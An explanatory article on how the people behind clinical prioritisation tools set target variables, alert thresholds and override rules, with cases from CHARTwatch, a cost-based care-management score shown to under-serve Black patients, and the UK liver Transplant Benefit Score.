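# Who decides which AI recommendations about patient priority reach clinicians

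## How an AI recommendation about patient priority reaches a clinician

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide which patients get attention, a test, a bed or an organ first. The software is a type of clinical decision support system, a program that gives clinicians predictions or recommendations about a patient. Here, a recommendation means any model output meant to guide care, whether a risk score, a place in a ranked list, an alert on a phone or a written suggestion.

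In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) estimate that 71% of American hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic health record in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About half of the invited hospitals responded, and the analysts weighted the replies to correct for nonresponse. Adoption was 86% among hospitals that belong to a larger system and 37% among independent ones. The most common use was predicting how an inpatient's condition would develop.

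Before an alert reaches a ward nurse's phone, other people have decided what the model predicts, how high the predicted risk must be to trigger an alert, and who receives it. Some of these people work at the hospital and others at a software company, and the nurse may not know any of them.

### Triage and the grounds for going first

The word triage comes from the French *trier*, to sort. In *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, Basu (2026) credits modern triage to Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the 1790s who treated the most dangerously wounded first, "without regard to rank or distinction". Before Larrey, armies had sorted their wounded by rank.

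*Emergency department triage* (Aacharya, Gastmans and Denier, 2011) lists three conditions for triage: resources are at least modestly scarce, a health worker briefly assesses each patient, and that worker follows an established plan to decide the treatment or its priority. Most emergency departments now use plans with five levels, each with a longest acceptable wait. People chose these limits, and they differ between scales. An "urgent" patient should see a clinician within 30 minutes on the Australasian scale and within 60 on the Manchester scale, which hospitals in England and Scotland use.

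Four grounds for putting one patient ahead of another recur in this literature: urgency (how soon harm will follow without treatment), need (how badly off the patient is), expected benefit (how much treatment would improve the outcome) and waiting time (how long the patient has already queued). Different grounds can favor different patients. Suppose a hospital has a young man whose blood pressure is falling from a treatable infection, a woman close to death from an incurable cancer, and a retired teacher who has waited eleven months for a new hip. The young man comes first on urgency and expected benefit. The woman may have the greatest need, though intensive care would do little for her, and the teacher has waited longest.

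Ethical theory does not remove the conflict. Aacharya and colleagues find a difficulty in each of three principles of justice. Equality suggests first come, first served, which makes poor use of scarce staff. Utility means seeking the greatest total benefit, but it does not specify what counts as benefit (lives, years of life, restored function, relief of suffering), and it can justify a worse outcome for some patients. Priority to the worst-off could commit a great deal of care to people unlikely to survive, so its defenders would probably limit it to patients whom treatment can save. Waiting time is not a neutral tiebreaker either, because *Systemising triage* points out in its analysis of pandemic guidelines that the order of arrival depends on how near people live to a hospital and how easily they can travel.

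For planned operations, where the wait can last months, hospitals often consider both urgency and waiting time. In *A model to prioritize access to elective surgery*, urgency describes the patient's condition, and priority is a score that starts from urgency and grows with time on the list.

Opinion research has not produced an agreed set of weights for ranking patients. In *The acceptability of waiting times for elective general surgery*, large majorities of doctors and patients supported ranking by clinical need, but patients, surgeons and general practitioners were ambivalent about or opposed to ranking by ability to benefit. In the experiment in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, by contrast, a patient's chance of survival and life expectancy influenced participants' choices most. The difference may be partly due to the setting, since one group was considering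 planned surgery and the other a triage dilemma.

A model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care produces a risk score, which estimates how much danger a patient is in but not how much that patient would gain from faster attention.

### From the record to the bedside

CHARTwatch, an early warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, is a useful case because its developers have published nearly the whole route from the system's output to the clinician. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes its launch in autumn 2020 on the general internal medicine ward, which has 78 beds and about 4,000 admissions a year.

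Every hour, a script fetches the age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs of all current patients, including a woman with pneumonia on that ward. It trims extreme values because the historical data included a body temperature of 6,932 °C. The model scores each six-hour window of her stay. A further calculation combines her latest score with its change since the previous window and since the start, and the software then places her in a low, medium or high risk group.

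The first choice is the **target variable**, the outcome a model is trained to predict. According to Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), the project began by asking patients, clinicians and hospital leaders what they would most want AI to predict. A leading answer was which patients might become sick enough to need intensive care or die. The developers trained the model on death on the ward and three kinds of transfer: to intensive care, to a four-bed unit for sicker patients, and to palliative care. They evaluated it only on death and transfer to intensive care. Because staff decide on transfers, a model trained this way learns partly from which patients the hospital's doctors chose to transfer in the past.

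The next step is to set the **alert threshold**, the score above which the system notifies someone. The Toronto clinicians wanted few false alerts and recommended a ratio of two false alerts to every true one. The developers then searched for a threshold at which 40% of flagged patients would go on to deteriorate.

If the pneumonia patient crosses that cut-off, an interrupting message goes to the doctor holding her team's phone, usually a resident, and to the charge nurse, who runs the shift. Doctors also see her risk group in the electronic list they use to organise their teams. Charge nurses receive an email twice a day covering every patient on the ward, which they use to match experienced nurses with high-risk patients and to avoid giving one nurse several of them. The palliative care team gets a daily list of patients newly at high risk and asks their doctors whether a consultation would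 help, since a patient in great danger may need comfort more than rescue.

After an alert, staff are supposed to measure the patient's vital signs every four hours. In an average week, they did so after about 65% of alerts in the first months and about 74% by early 2022. If nobody acts on an alert, the software sends nothing more about that patient for 48 hours, and after that only if the patient has left the high-risk group and returned to it. Another hospital could send an unanswered alert to a more senior doctor after half an hour.

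The last choice is **who may override** a recommendation, meaning which clinicians may decide to act against it. CHARTwatch does not order treatment or monitoring by itself, so a doctor who examines the patient and finds her well can leave her care unchanged. The hospital also set some limits on alerts in advance for everyone. The system holds back alerts for 24 hours after a patient returns from intensive care, and since March 2022 it has sent at most five alerts per patient.

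Unity Health Toronto reports a 26% reduction in unanticipated deaths on the ward after the tool's launch, with non-palliative deaths falling from 2.1% to 1.6% of patients. The study compared the periods before and after the launch, included wards that did not use the tool as a comparison, and did not assign patients at random. It evaluated the score, the alerts and the response protocol together, so it cannot show how much the prediction alone contributed.

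St. Michael's built its own system and could make all six choices. Elsewhere they are usually spread more widely.

| Choice | What it settles | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Target variable | What the model predicts | The vendor, or the hospital's own data team if it builds the model |
| Alert threshold | How high a risk triggers an alert | The vendor offers a default, which the hospital keeps or changes |
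| Recipient | Who learns of the risk | The hospital, through its managers and senior clinicians |
| Form of display | Interrupting message, list, number or colour | The vendor, with some adjustment by the hospital |
| If nobody acts | Whether the alert repeats, goes to someone else or lapses | The hospital, in its response protocol |
| Override | Who may set the recommendation aside | The hospital and professional rules, and in each case the treating clinician |

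Vendors have a large share in the decision because most hospitals buy their models. Chang and colleagues found that, among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 80% had models from the company that supplies their electronic record, 52% had models from other companies and 50% had some of their own. A hospital that buys a finished model also accepts the vendor's choice of target variable. Hospitals divide accountability for evaluating the models among several groups. A special committee or task force was named by 66%, department leaders by 60% and IT staff by 41%. These figures don't show who chooses a model's threshold, which is a separate job from evaluating its accuracy.

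Regulators mostly have an indirect role. For example, the American, Canadian and British medical device regulators have jointly issued ten principles for good machine learning practice, but others set the cut-off on a particular ward. Organ allocation is an exception, since national bodies commonly set the ranking rule.

### What a threshold trades

The alert threshold looks the most technical of the six choices. A hypothetical example shows what goes into setting it. A hospital has 1,000 ward patients, of whom 40 will deteriorate, and a model that it can run at either of two thresholds.

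| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 150 | 50 |
| Deteriorating patients caught | 30 | 20 |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alerts | 120 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 30/40 = 75% | 20/40 = 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 30/150 = 20% | 20/50 = 40% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Raising the threshold doubles the positive predictive value and spares staff 90 false alerts, but the system then misses deterioration in 10 more patients.

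*Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* reports tests of a model that predicts patient deterioration within six hours. At the lowest threshold tested, the model caught 74% of the patients who deteriorated, with a positive predictive value of 13%. A higher threshold raised that value to 41% but cut the share of patients caught to 29%.

Whether the exchange is worth making depends on how bad a false alert is and how good a true one is. Call the cost of a false alert *c* and the benefit of a true alert *b*, and let *p* be a patient's risk. An alert about this patient brings the benefit *b* with probability *p* and the cost *c* with probability 1 − *p*. On average it does more good than harm when

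*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p* × (*b* + *c*) > *c*, and so the rule is to alert when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give the same rule and define the benefit as the harm a patient suffers when the model misses the illness minus the harm that remains when the model catches it.

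Suppose a ward regards one caught deterioration as worth nine false alerts, so that *b* = 9*c*. The rule gives *c*/(9*c* + *c*), or 10%. That is also the risk in the group between the two thresholds. Lowering the threshold adds 100 alerts, and 10 of those 100 patients deteriorate. For this ward the two thresholds come out exactly level, because 10 extra catches worth nine each balance 90 extra false alerts. A ward that valued a catch at 15 false alerts should take the low threshold, and a ward that valued it at four should take the high one. All three wards could have the same model and the same patients. They would differ only in their judgement of what a missed deterioration is worth in staff time, which no amount of patient data can supply. (The 10% is an average for the group. If the model can tell riskier patients within it from safer ones, the first ward would do better still with a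 cut-off somewhere between the two.)

A threshold chosen on purely statistical grounds also contains an unstated value judgement. Wynants and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the harm of a needless operation at 5 and the benefit of finding a cancer at 80, which gives a threshold of 5/85, or about 6%. The threshold that misclassifies the fewest patients in their data is 31%, but using it assumes that a missed cancer and a needless operation are equally bad, and few patients would agree. The values behind a threshold can also be calculated from the threshold itself. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%, which means he treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

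The rule relies on two assumptions that may not hold on a real ward. The first is that the score is calibrated, meaning that about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% do deteriorate. The second is that the harm from a false alert stays the same however many alerts staff receive. Staff tend to ignore alerts when many are false or unhelpful, which is known as alert fatigue. At the low threshold in the example, four in five alerts are false. If staff ignored one alert in three, regardless of the patient, only 20 of the 30 true alerts would get a response. The high threshold achieves the same result with 100 fewer interruptions, provided staff answer every alert. *MEWS++*, a study of another deterioration model, cites evidence in its introduction that staff respond more slowly as the number of alarms needing no action rises. A false alert therefore takes up a nurse's time and also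 makes staff less responsive to the next true one.

This helps to explain why clinicians tend to set a limit on false alerts without stating how they weigh a false alert against a true one. The Toronto limit of two false alerts for each true one is stricter than it looks, because it covers all flagged patients, including very sick patients whom everyone would agree to flag, whereas the rule concerns the patient right at the cut-off. For the 1,000 patients, the high threshold meets the limit, with 1.5 false alerts for each true one, but the low threshold, with four, does not. A ward with *b* = 9*c* would find the two thresholds equally good. The system exceeded the limit in live operation, where its positive predictive value, counting all four outcomes used in training, was 27% rather than the intended 40%, or about 2.7 false alerts for each true one. Staff may have found that tolerable because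 the whole ward averaged 2.6 alerts a day.

Other developers start from workload. *From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that the clinical team agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its illustration, a 20-bed intensive care unit produces 120 scores a day, so a limit of two alerts a day means that no more than 1.7% of scores may trigger one. In *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, the developers accepted warnings about 30 minutes later than a statistically optimal cut-off would give, to keep the number of alarms manageable.

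Sometimes a threshold has no reasoning behind it. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside system whose developers found that their code contained a fixed cut-off of 0.72 that nobody had derived from anything. At that cut-off, the system caught 12.9% of the hospital stays in which a patient deteriorated.

A separate dispute is whether *b* and *c* should express the values of patients, nurses or hospital managers. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors' judgements of benefit and harm tend to differ from patients', and hold that the patients' views ultimately matter more. They add that false alarms do more harm where waiting lists are long, because they delay treatment for other people.

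### Where a person stands in the loop

Hospitals often respond to worries about such choices by saying that a human remains in the loop, meaning that a person must review the system's output, or can change it, before it takes effect. How much control that person has varies greatly between arrangements.

In a screening design, a person decides which of the model's outputs to pass on to bedside staff. The Advanced Alert Monitor, a deterioration model that has improved patient outcomes, works with dedicated surveillance teams, which *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* describes as a crucial part of its success. Screening protects bedside staff from false alerts, but they may never hear about a patient whose alert the screener didn't pass on.

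In a confirming design, nothing happens until a person approves. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, tested a version in which the software talks with the patient and agrees on a plan, and a clinician later signs it off or rejects it and arranges an ordinary consultation. In other designs, the output stands unless someone changes it. For instance, an emergency department might let software assign each arrival a triage level that the nurse can edit. The two designs may produce the same decisions on a quiet day, but on a busy one an unconfirmed plan waits, while an uncorrected triage level determines who sees a doctor next. How useful the human check is therefore depends on what happens if nobody acts. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it, can weaken the check in either design.

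Strictly, auditing falls outside the definition, because the output has already taken effect, and it can help only later patients. But it can still change the system. *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings* describes a cancer service where patients' own symptom reports set off alerts, without any AI. Managers reviewing the alert rates noticed a great many alerts for pain on the day after surgery, when pain is normal, so the service stopped certain answers from triggering alerts in the first days after an operation.

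Lawton and colleagues also asked clinicians which role they wanted. Practising doctors held simulated consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean section, using mock software with prewritten outputs. They generally preferred the version that showed relevant facts and risk figures without a recommendation. These were treatment decisions with time for conversation, so the preference may not carry over to a busy resident with a dozen patients. Their warning about responsibility applies more widely. A clinician who acts as the final check can become a "liability sink", taking the blame for harm that began with other people's earlier choices. One remedy they propose is that companies tell clinicians a tool's decision thresholds.

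## Choosing what to predict: the US care-management algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for illness

A clinician can know a tool's alert threshold without knowing whether its score measures the right thing. In the 2010s, American hospitals bought a risk score that was already set to predict patients' costs, although the hospitals wanted to know how ill the patients were.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had data that outsiders rarely see for a commercial product, so they could compare the score's inputs, target variable and output with what later happened to the patients. Their article does not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies it as Impact Pro, which hospitals bought from Optum, the health services division of UnitedHealth Group. The group also owns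 the largest health insurer in the United States.

### The programme and its two cut-offs

Health systems used the score to fill places in "high-risk care management" programmes. These coordinate care for people with complex illnesses and give them extra help, such as a team of dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The help is expensive, so a programme can take only a few patients.

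Ideally, places in the programme would go to the patients who would benefit most. Estimating benefit is hard because it means predicting how each patient would fare both with the programme and without it. Health systems therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and tried to predict need instead. The manufacturer then used cost to represent need. Its software used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

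At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received information from the patient's records and claims and was asked to consider whether the programme would help. Of every 1,000 patients, 30 were automatic candidates, another 420 were left for doctors to consider, and 550 were not referred. Only about 13 in 1,000 enrolled, so most automatic candidates did not enrol.

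In an invented example, two men of 58 have diabetes, high blood pressure and early kidney disease, all equally advanced. Martin has a desk job near the hospital. Last year he saw two specialists, had several tests and filled every prescription, and his insurer paid $9,000. Curtis has the same insurance but drives a delivery van and loses pay whenever he takes time off. He saw his doctor twice, and his insurer paid $2,500. The model predicts that the insurer will spend about as much on each man this year as it did last year. If the referral cut-off corresponds to predicted spending of $5,500, only Martin's doctor receives a prompt.

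Both predictions may be right, so a test of the model's accuracy would reveal no error. If Curtis's diabetes puts him in hospital, his score will rise because hospital stays are expensive, but by then it will be too late for the programme to prevent the emergency, as it was meant to. The calculation does not use either man's race, but it produces a racial bias when one racial group faces obstacles like Curtis's more often than another.

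### Equal scores, unequal illness

The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. All were insured under contracts that made the hospital bear part of the financial risk of their care. The researchers grouped patients by score and compared how ill the Black and White patients in each group were.

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their HbA1c, the standard measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier research on blood sugar and survival, the researchers estimated that this gap corresponded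 to a 30% difference in mortality.

As a forecast of spending, however, the same score treated the two groups almost equally. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 in the year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The researchers' test for bias makes the contrast precise. For a score *R* and an outcome *Y*, there is no bias when

average *Y* among Black patients with score *R* = average *Y* among White patients with score *R*

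The two sides are roughly equal when *Y* is next year's cost, but the left side is larger when *Y* is the number of chronic conditions.

Both results can hold because less money went on Black patients who were equally ill: $1,801 less a year for the same number of conditions, or $1,144 less for the same specific conditions. In a simplified version, suppose each condition adds *k* dollars to a patient's yearly cost, and a Black patient costs *d* dollars less than an equally ill White patient. Let *h*(B) and *h*(W) be the numbers of conditions that a Black and a White patient have. If the two patients have the same predicted cost, then

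*k* × *h*(B) − *d* = *k* × *h*(W), and so *h*(B) = *h*(W) + *d*/*k*

With *d* at $1,800 and an invented *k* of $3,000, the Black patient has 0.6 more conditions than the white patient at every score. A more accurate forecast of spending would not close this gap, because it comes from the spending itself.

Comparing average scores would not have revealed the problem. Black patients scored slightly higher than White patients, at the 52nd percentile on average against the 50th, and their total costs were higher. But they were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, and their scores were not high enough to reflect this. A hospital that checks a model on each subgroup before launch could also miss the problem if it checks only how well the model predicts its target, in this case cost.

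Obermeyer and colleagues draw on earlier research for two kinds of explanation of why less money was spent on Black patients' care, even though everyone had insurance. Poorer patients find it harder to use their insurance because of distance, transport, work or child care. Race can also matter directly, through discrimination, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, or long-standing mistrust. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Black patients also had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, a pattern that would fit patients getting care late.

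The researchers ran a simulation to express the disparity in terms of places on the programme. They compared the White patient just above a cut-off with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among those above the 97th percentile, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure, which news reports often repeated, measures the size of the disparity. A better model would not necessarily reach it, because the swaps relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which a model has to predict.

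### Retraining the model on other targets

As a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues built three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. They trained the models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the remaining third, again without using race. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

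| Target variable | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The commercial product's share was 17.7%, but that figure is not directly comparable because the manufacturer had trained the product on national data. The models differed much less in accuracy, so someone comparing them on accuracy alone could have justified choosing any of the three.

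The model trained to predict illness captured almost as much avoidable cost as the model trained on total cost (18.2% against 18.7%), although it found fewer of the patients who would cost most overall. Avoidable cost is the part that a care-management programme can hope to reduce, so a payer that switched from cost to illness might lose less money than it expected. If the payer's aim is to reduce avoidable cost, the model trained on avoidable cost does better than either, and it also selects about 50% more Black patients than the total-cost model.

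### What the doctors could correct

The score did not enrol anyone by itself, and doctors could correct its ranking for the patients they saw. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with groups of the same size that the researchers selected by other rules.

| How the 1.3% were selected | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
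| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted illness overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The programme enrolled slightly more Black patients than a random draw from the same score groups would have, though the difference could have been due to chance. The enrolled patients had no more illnesses than the random group. Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have almost doubled the amount of chronic illness the programme reached.

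It would be unfair to blame the doctors for all of this. Enrolment also depended on which practice a patient used, whether the patient lived in a nursing home, and other administrative matters that the simulations could not fully reproduce. The hospital had also asked doctors who would benefit, so a doctor might reasonably have passed over a very sick patient whom extra appointments would not help. Still, the figures are little evidence that human review removed much of the bias.

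Doctors were not asked about patients who scored below the 55th percentile. A doctor who receives a list can remove a patient who turns out to be well, but cannot tell from the list whether a missing patient is sick or does not need help. Curtis's doctor might have put him forward at once if asked. Reviewing the doctors' overrides would not have revealed the omission either, because those records cover only patients who scored high enough to be referred to a doctor.

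How much a bad cut-off matters for the programme as a whole depends on how many places it has. This programme had 13 places for every 1,000 patients, and there were enough very sick people above the cut-off to fill it several times over. That is probably why dropping the commercial score altogether raised the simulated share of Black patients only a little, from 26.9% to 29.2%. A bad cut-off would matter more in a larger programme. Whatever the programme's size, someone like Curtis could not get a place through the score until his spending rose.

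### The vendor's answer and the case for cost

Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes a statement in which UnitedHealth Group defended the score as one of many elements in selecting patients, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the individual. The enrolment figures from this hospital offer that argument little support. The company also told the Star Tribune that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", and that the product used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care. The claim about cost is correct, but the dispute is over using a cost forecast to decide who gets extra care.

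Cynthia Burghard, an analyst at IDC Health Insights, asked in the Fierce Healthcare report whether the fault lay with the tool or with how one medical centre had used it. She argued that good practice combines several kinds of information and that hospitals should involve clinicians when they buy such software. She also described the product as a rules-based system rather than AI, though the choice of what to predict matters just as much for either.

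A developer has sound reasons to start with cost. Insurers record it for every member in the same unit, whereas health has many dimensions and no single agreed measure. Cost also matters to whoever pays, including a hospital whose contract makes it responsible for overspending. The programme was partly intended to reduce costs, and the patients who will cost the most might well have the most to gain from it. The manufacturer also followed industry practice. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost, and nonprofit hospitals and government agencies built similar models.

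The weak point is the assumption that patients with high costs will also benefit highly from care management. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management works mainly by preventing the crises that lead to emergency care, and that it increases spending on primary care and help at home. According to *From Data to Wisdom* (2026), which discusses actuarial models, spending forecasts are acceptable for tasks such as setting prices and reserves, but predicted spending alone may be the wrong basis for finding people who would benefit from more care.

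Counting illnesses has a similar flaw, because a condition appears in the record only after someone diagnoses it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis caused by substandard care and poor access among the ways medical data come to disadvantage some groups. If Curtis rarely sees a doctor, his count may be too low as well. A model trained on diagnoses could still underestimate the needs of people with poor access to care, though by less than a model trained on cost. Blood tests help only with patients who have had them. A count of illnesses also doesn't show who would gain most from the programme, which was the original question.

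### What followed

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The disparity was therefore not limited to one hospital, which answers part of Burghard's question. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model and its inputs but trained it on an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. The two groups planned to include such improvements in a later version of the product, and the researchers worked on this without pay.

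Regulators in New York responded within days. On 25 October 2019 the heads of the state's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group's chief executive, asking the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or to stop using it. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, the letter cited a state law that bars insurers from relying on or producing a discriminatory algorithm. It left the burden of proof with the company that had chosen the target, and did not ask each hospital to find the bias for itself. (Bias in clinical decision support is also the subject of California's SB 503.)

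*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) reports a new audit of two simple models that used the original study's inputs and differed only in their target. One predicted cost and the other predicted the number of chronic conditions. Training on conditions again reduced the gap substantially. The audit estimated the difference between the two models at 0.47 conditions (margin 0.35 to 0.58), compared with an average of 1.35 conditions per patient. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart tracings, describes the same danger in clinical models generally. When access to care shapes the recorded outcome, a model can predict that outcome accurately and still misrepresent the illness behind it.

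Neither of these works audits a care-management product that hospitals use today. The percentages from the 2019 study are for one score and one hospital's patients from 2013 to 2015. A current product could do better or worse, depending on what its developer trained it to predict.

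## Ranking patients for a scarce organ: the UK liver allocation score

Doctors who used the American care-management score could still choose among the patients referred to them, but British doctors have less discretion over who receives a liver. For most livers from donors who die of a brain injury, a national formula ranks individual patients on the waiting list, and their own doctors cannot move them up.

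The formula is the Transplant Benefit Score, which NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, introduced in March 2018. It is a statistical model, not machine learning. Statisticians fitted its equations to the records of past patients, and the equations stay fixed until they refit them. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues call it AI only in the loose sense that data shaped it and that it is too complex for doctors or patients to grasp. A reader of their essay objected even to that use of the term. Whatever the model is called, a patient's place on the waiting list depends on a target that other people chose years earlier.

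### From two survival estimates to one rank

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre ranked its own patients by estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a temporary working unit began looking in November 2013 for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. A year later, the unit recommended ranking patients by benefit.

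The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains that the health service weighed three goals, each of which would put a different patient first. Ranking by need, as most countries do, prioritises the sickest. Ranking by utility favours whoever will live longest with the new liver. Ranking by benefit favours whoever gains the most extra life, typically someone likely to die soon without a transplant and to do well with one.

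When a liver becomes available from a donor who has died by brain-stem criteria, patients in immediate danger and some who need several organs get the first offers. If none of them takes it, the software usually turns to the adults on the ordinary list and does the following for each one:

1. It estimates how long the patient would live without a transplant, using age, type of liver disease and blood results such as creatinine, bilirubin and sodium.
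2. It estimates how long the patient would live with this particular liver, adding facts about the donor such as age and diabetes.
3. It subtracts the first estimate from the second, counting only the next five years.

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. If that patient's team declines, the offer passes down the list. The order can change from one liver to the next because the calculation includes the donor's details. About one in ten livers at this stage is randomly selected to go instead to a separate group of patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, whom the scheme ranks by waiting time.

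### How a five-year limit can count against the young

Suppose that Nadia is 28 and Colin is 62, and that each faces a steady yearly death rate *r*. The expected number of years that a person lives within the next *T* years is then

(1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*

Suppose Nadia's annual death rate is 0.20 without a transplant and 0.025 with one, and Colin's is 0.50 without and 0.06 with. Over five years, Nadia can expect to live 3.2 years without the liver and 4.7 with it, so her score is 1.5. Colin can expect 1.8 and 4.3, so his score is 2.5 and he gets the liver. The result depends on how many years the formula covers.

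| Period counted | Nadia's gain in years | Colin's gain in years | Who gets the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5 | 2.5 | Colin |
| 10 years | 4.5 | 5.5 | Colin |
| 20 years | 10.8 | 9.6 | Nadia |
| Whole life | 35.0 | 14.7 | Nadia |

Under the five-year limit, better surgery could not put Nadia ahead of Colin. Even if a transplant guaranteed her the full five years, her score would be 5 − 3.2, or 1.8. She could overtake him only by becoming sicker. A ten-year limit would not have helped her either, because with these invented rates the order changes at just over 15 years.

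The real score appears to work in a similar way. Narayanan and colleagues report that about 85% of recipients survive five years, so that expected survival with a transplant comes out at about 4.5 years for most groups of patients. (The British Liver Trust describes the calculation in terms of the chance of being alive at five years, but the limit has the same effect on either measure.) If the "with" figure is nearly the same for everybody, then

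score ≈ 4.5 − expected years without a transplant

and a formula that its designers chose for measuring benefit mostly measures need. An older patient with the same blood results is usually in more danger, and so ranks higher. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a paper from May 2020, contains figures that fit this account. In updated data, a patient's age was a statistically significant predictor of survival on the waiting list but not of survival after a transplant.

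The developers chose five years because they had no data for a longer period. As with the American cost score, the problem was the target variable, but here a patient group objected through official channels in 2015, three years before the launch. The group said the five-year limit would underestimate the years a young person stood to gain.

### What happened to younger patients

BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. Under the old system, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* (2023), people aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, around 40 days longer than the over-60s. The gap therefore grew almost fourfold, which is different from the fourfold wait in the BBC headline. NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC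 that it had to make difficult decisions and that the system was saving lives.

In November 2023 the Financial Times published an investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. As Narayanan and colleagues retell it, she learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors did not know the basics of how it worked, and health service staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand it. She worked out how the score treated younger patients by using an online calculator that Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, built with his team. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority "no matter how ill".

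A later modelling study by some of the score's critics is slightly more qualified than Trivedi's absolute claim. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, quotes the study's finding that older patients who are not yet ill enough to qualify for the list can have a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease. If the model ranks someone who does not qualify above someone in urgent need, the problem is more serious than a few weeks' extra waiting.

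The main evidence in favour of the scheme is data on deaths. After it was introduced, mortality evened out across the age range, which suggests that older patients had been doing worse before. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period to September 2025, between 6% and 12% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Within two years of joining, the range was 9% to 14%, compared with 12% to 14% before. Results were clearly better than under the old system in the best years and about the same in the worst. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly.

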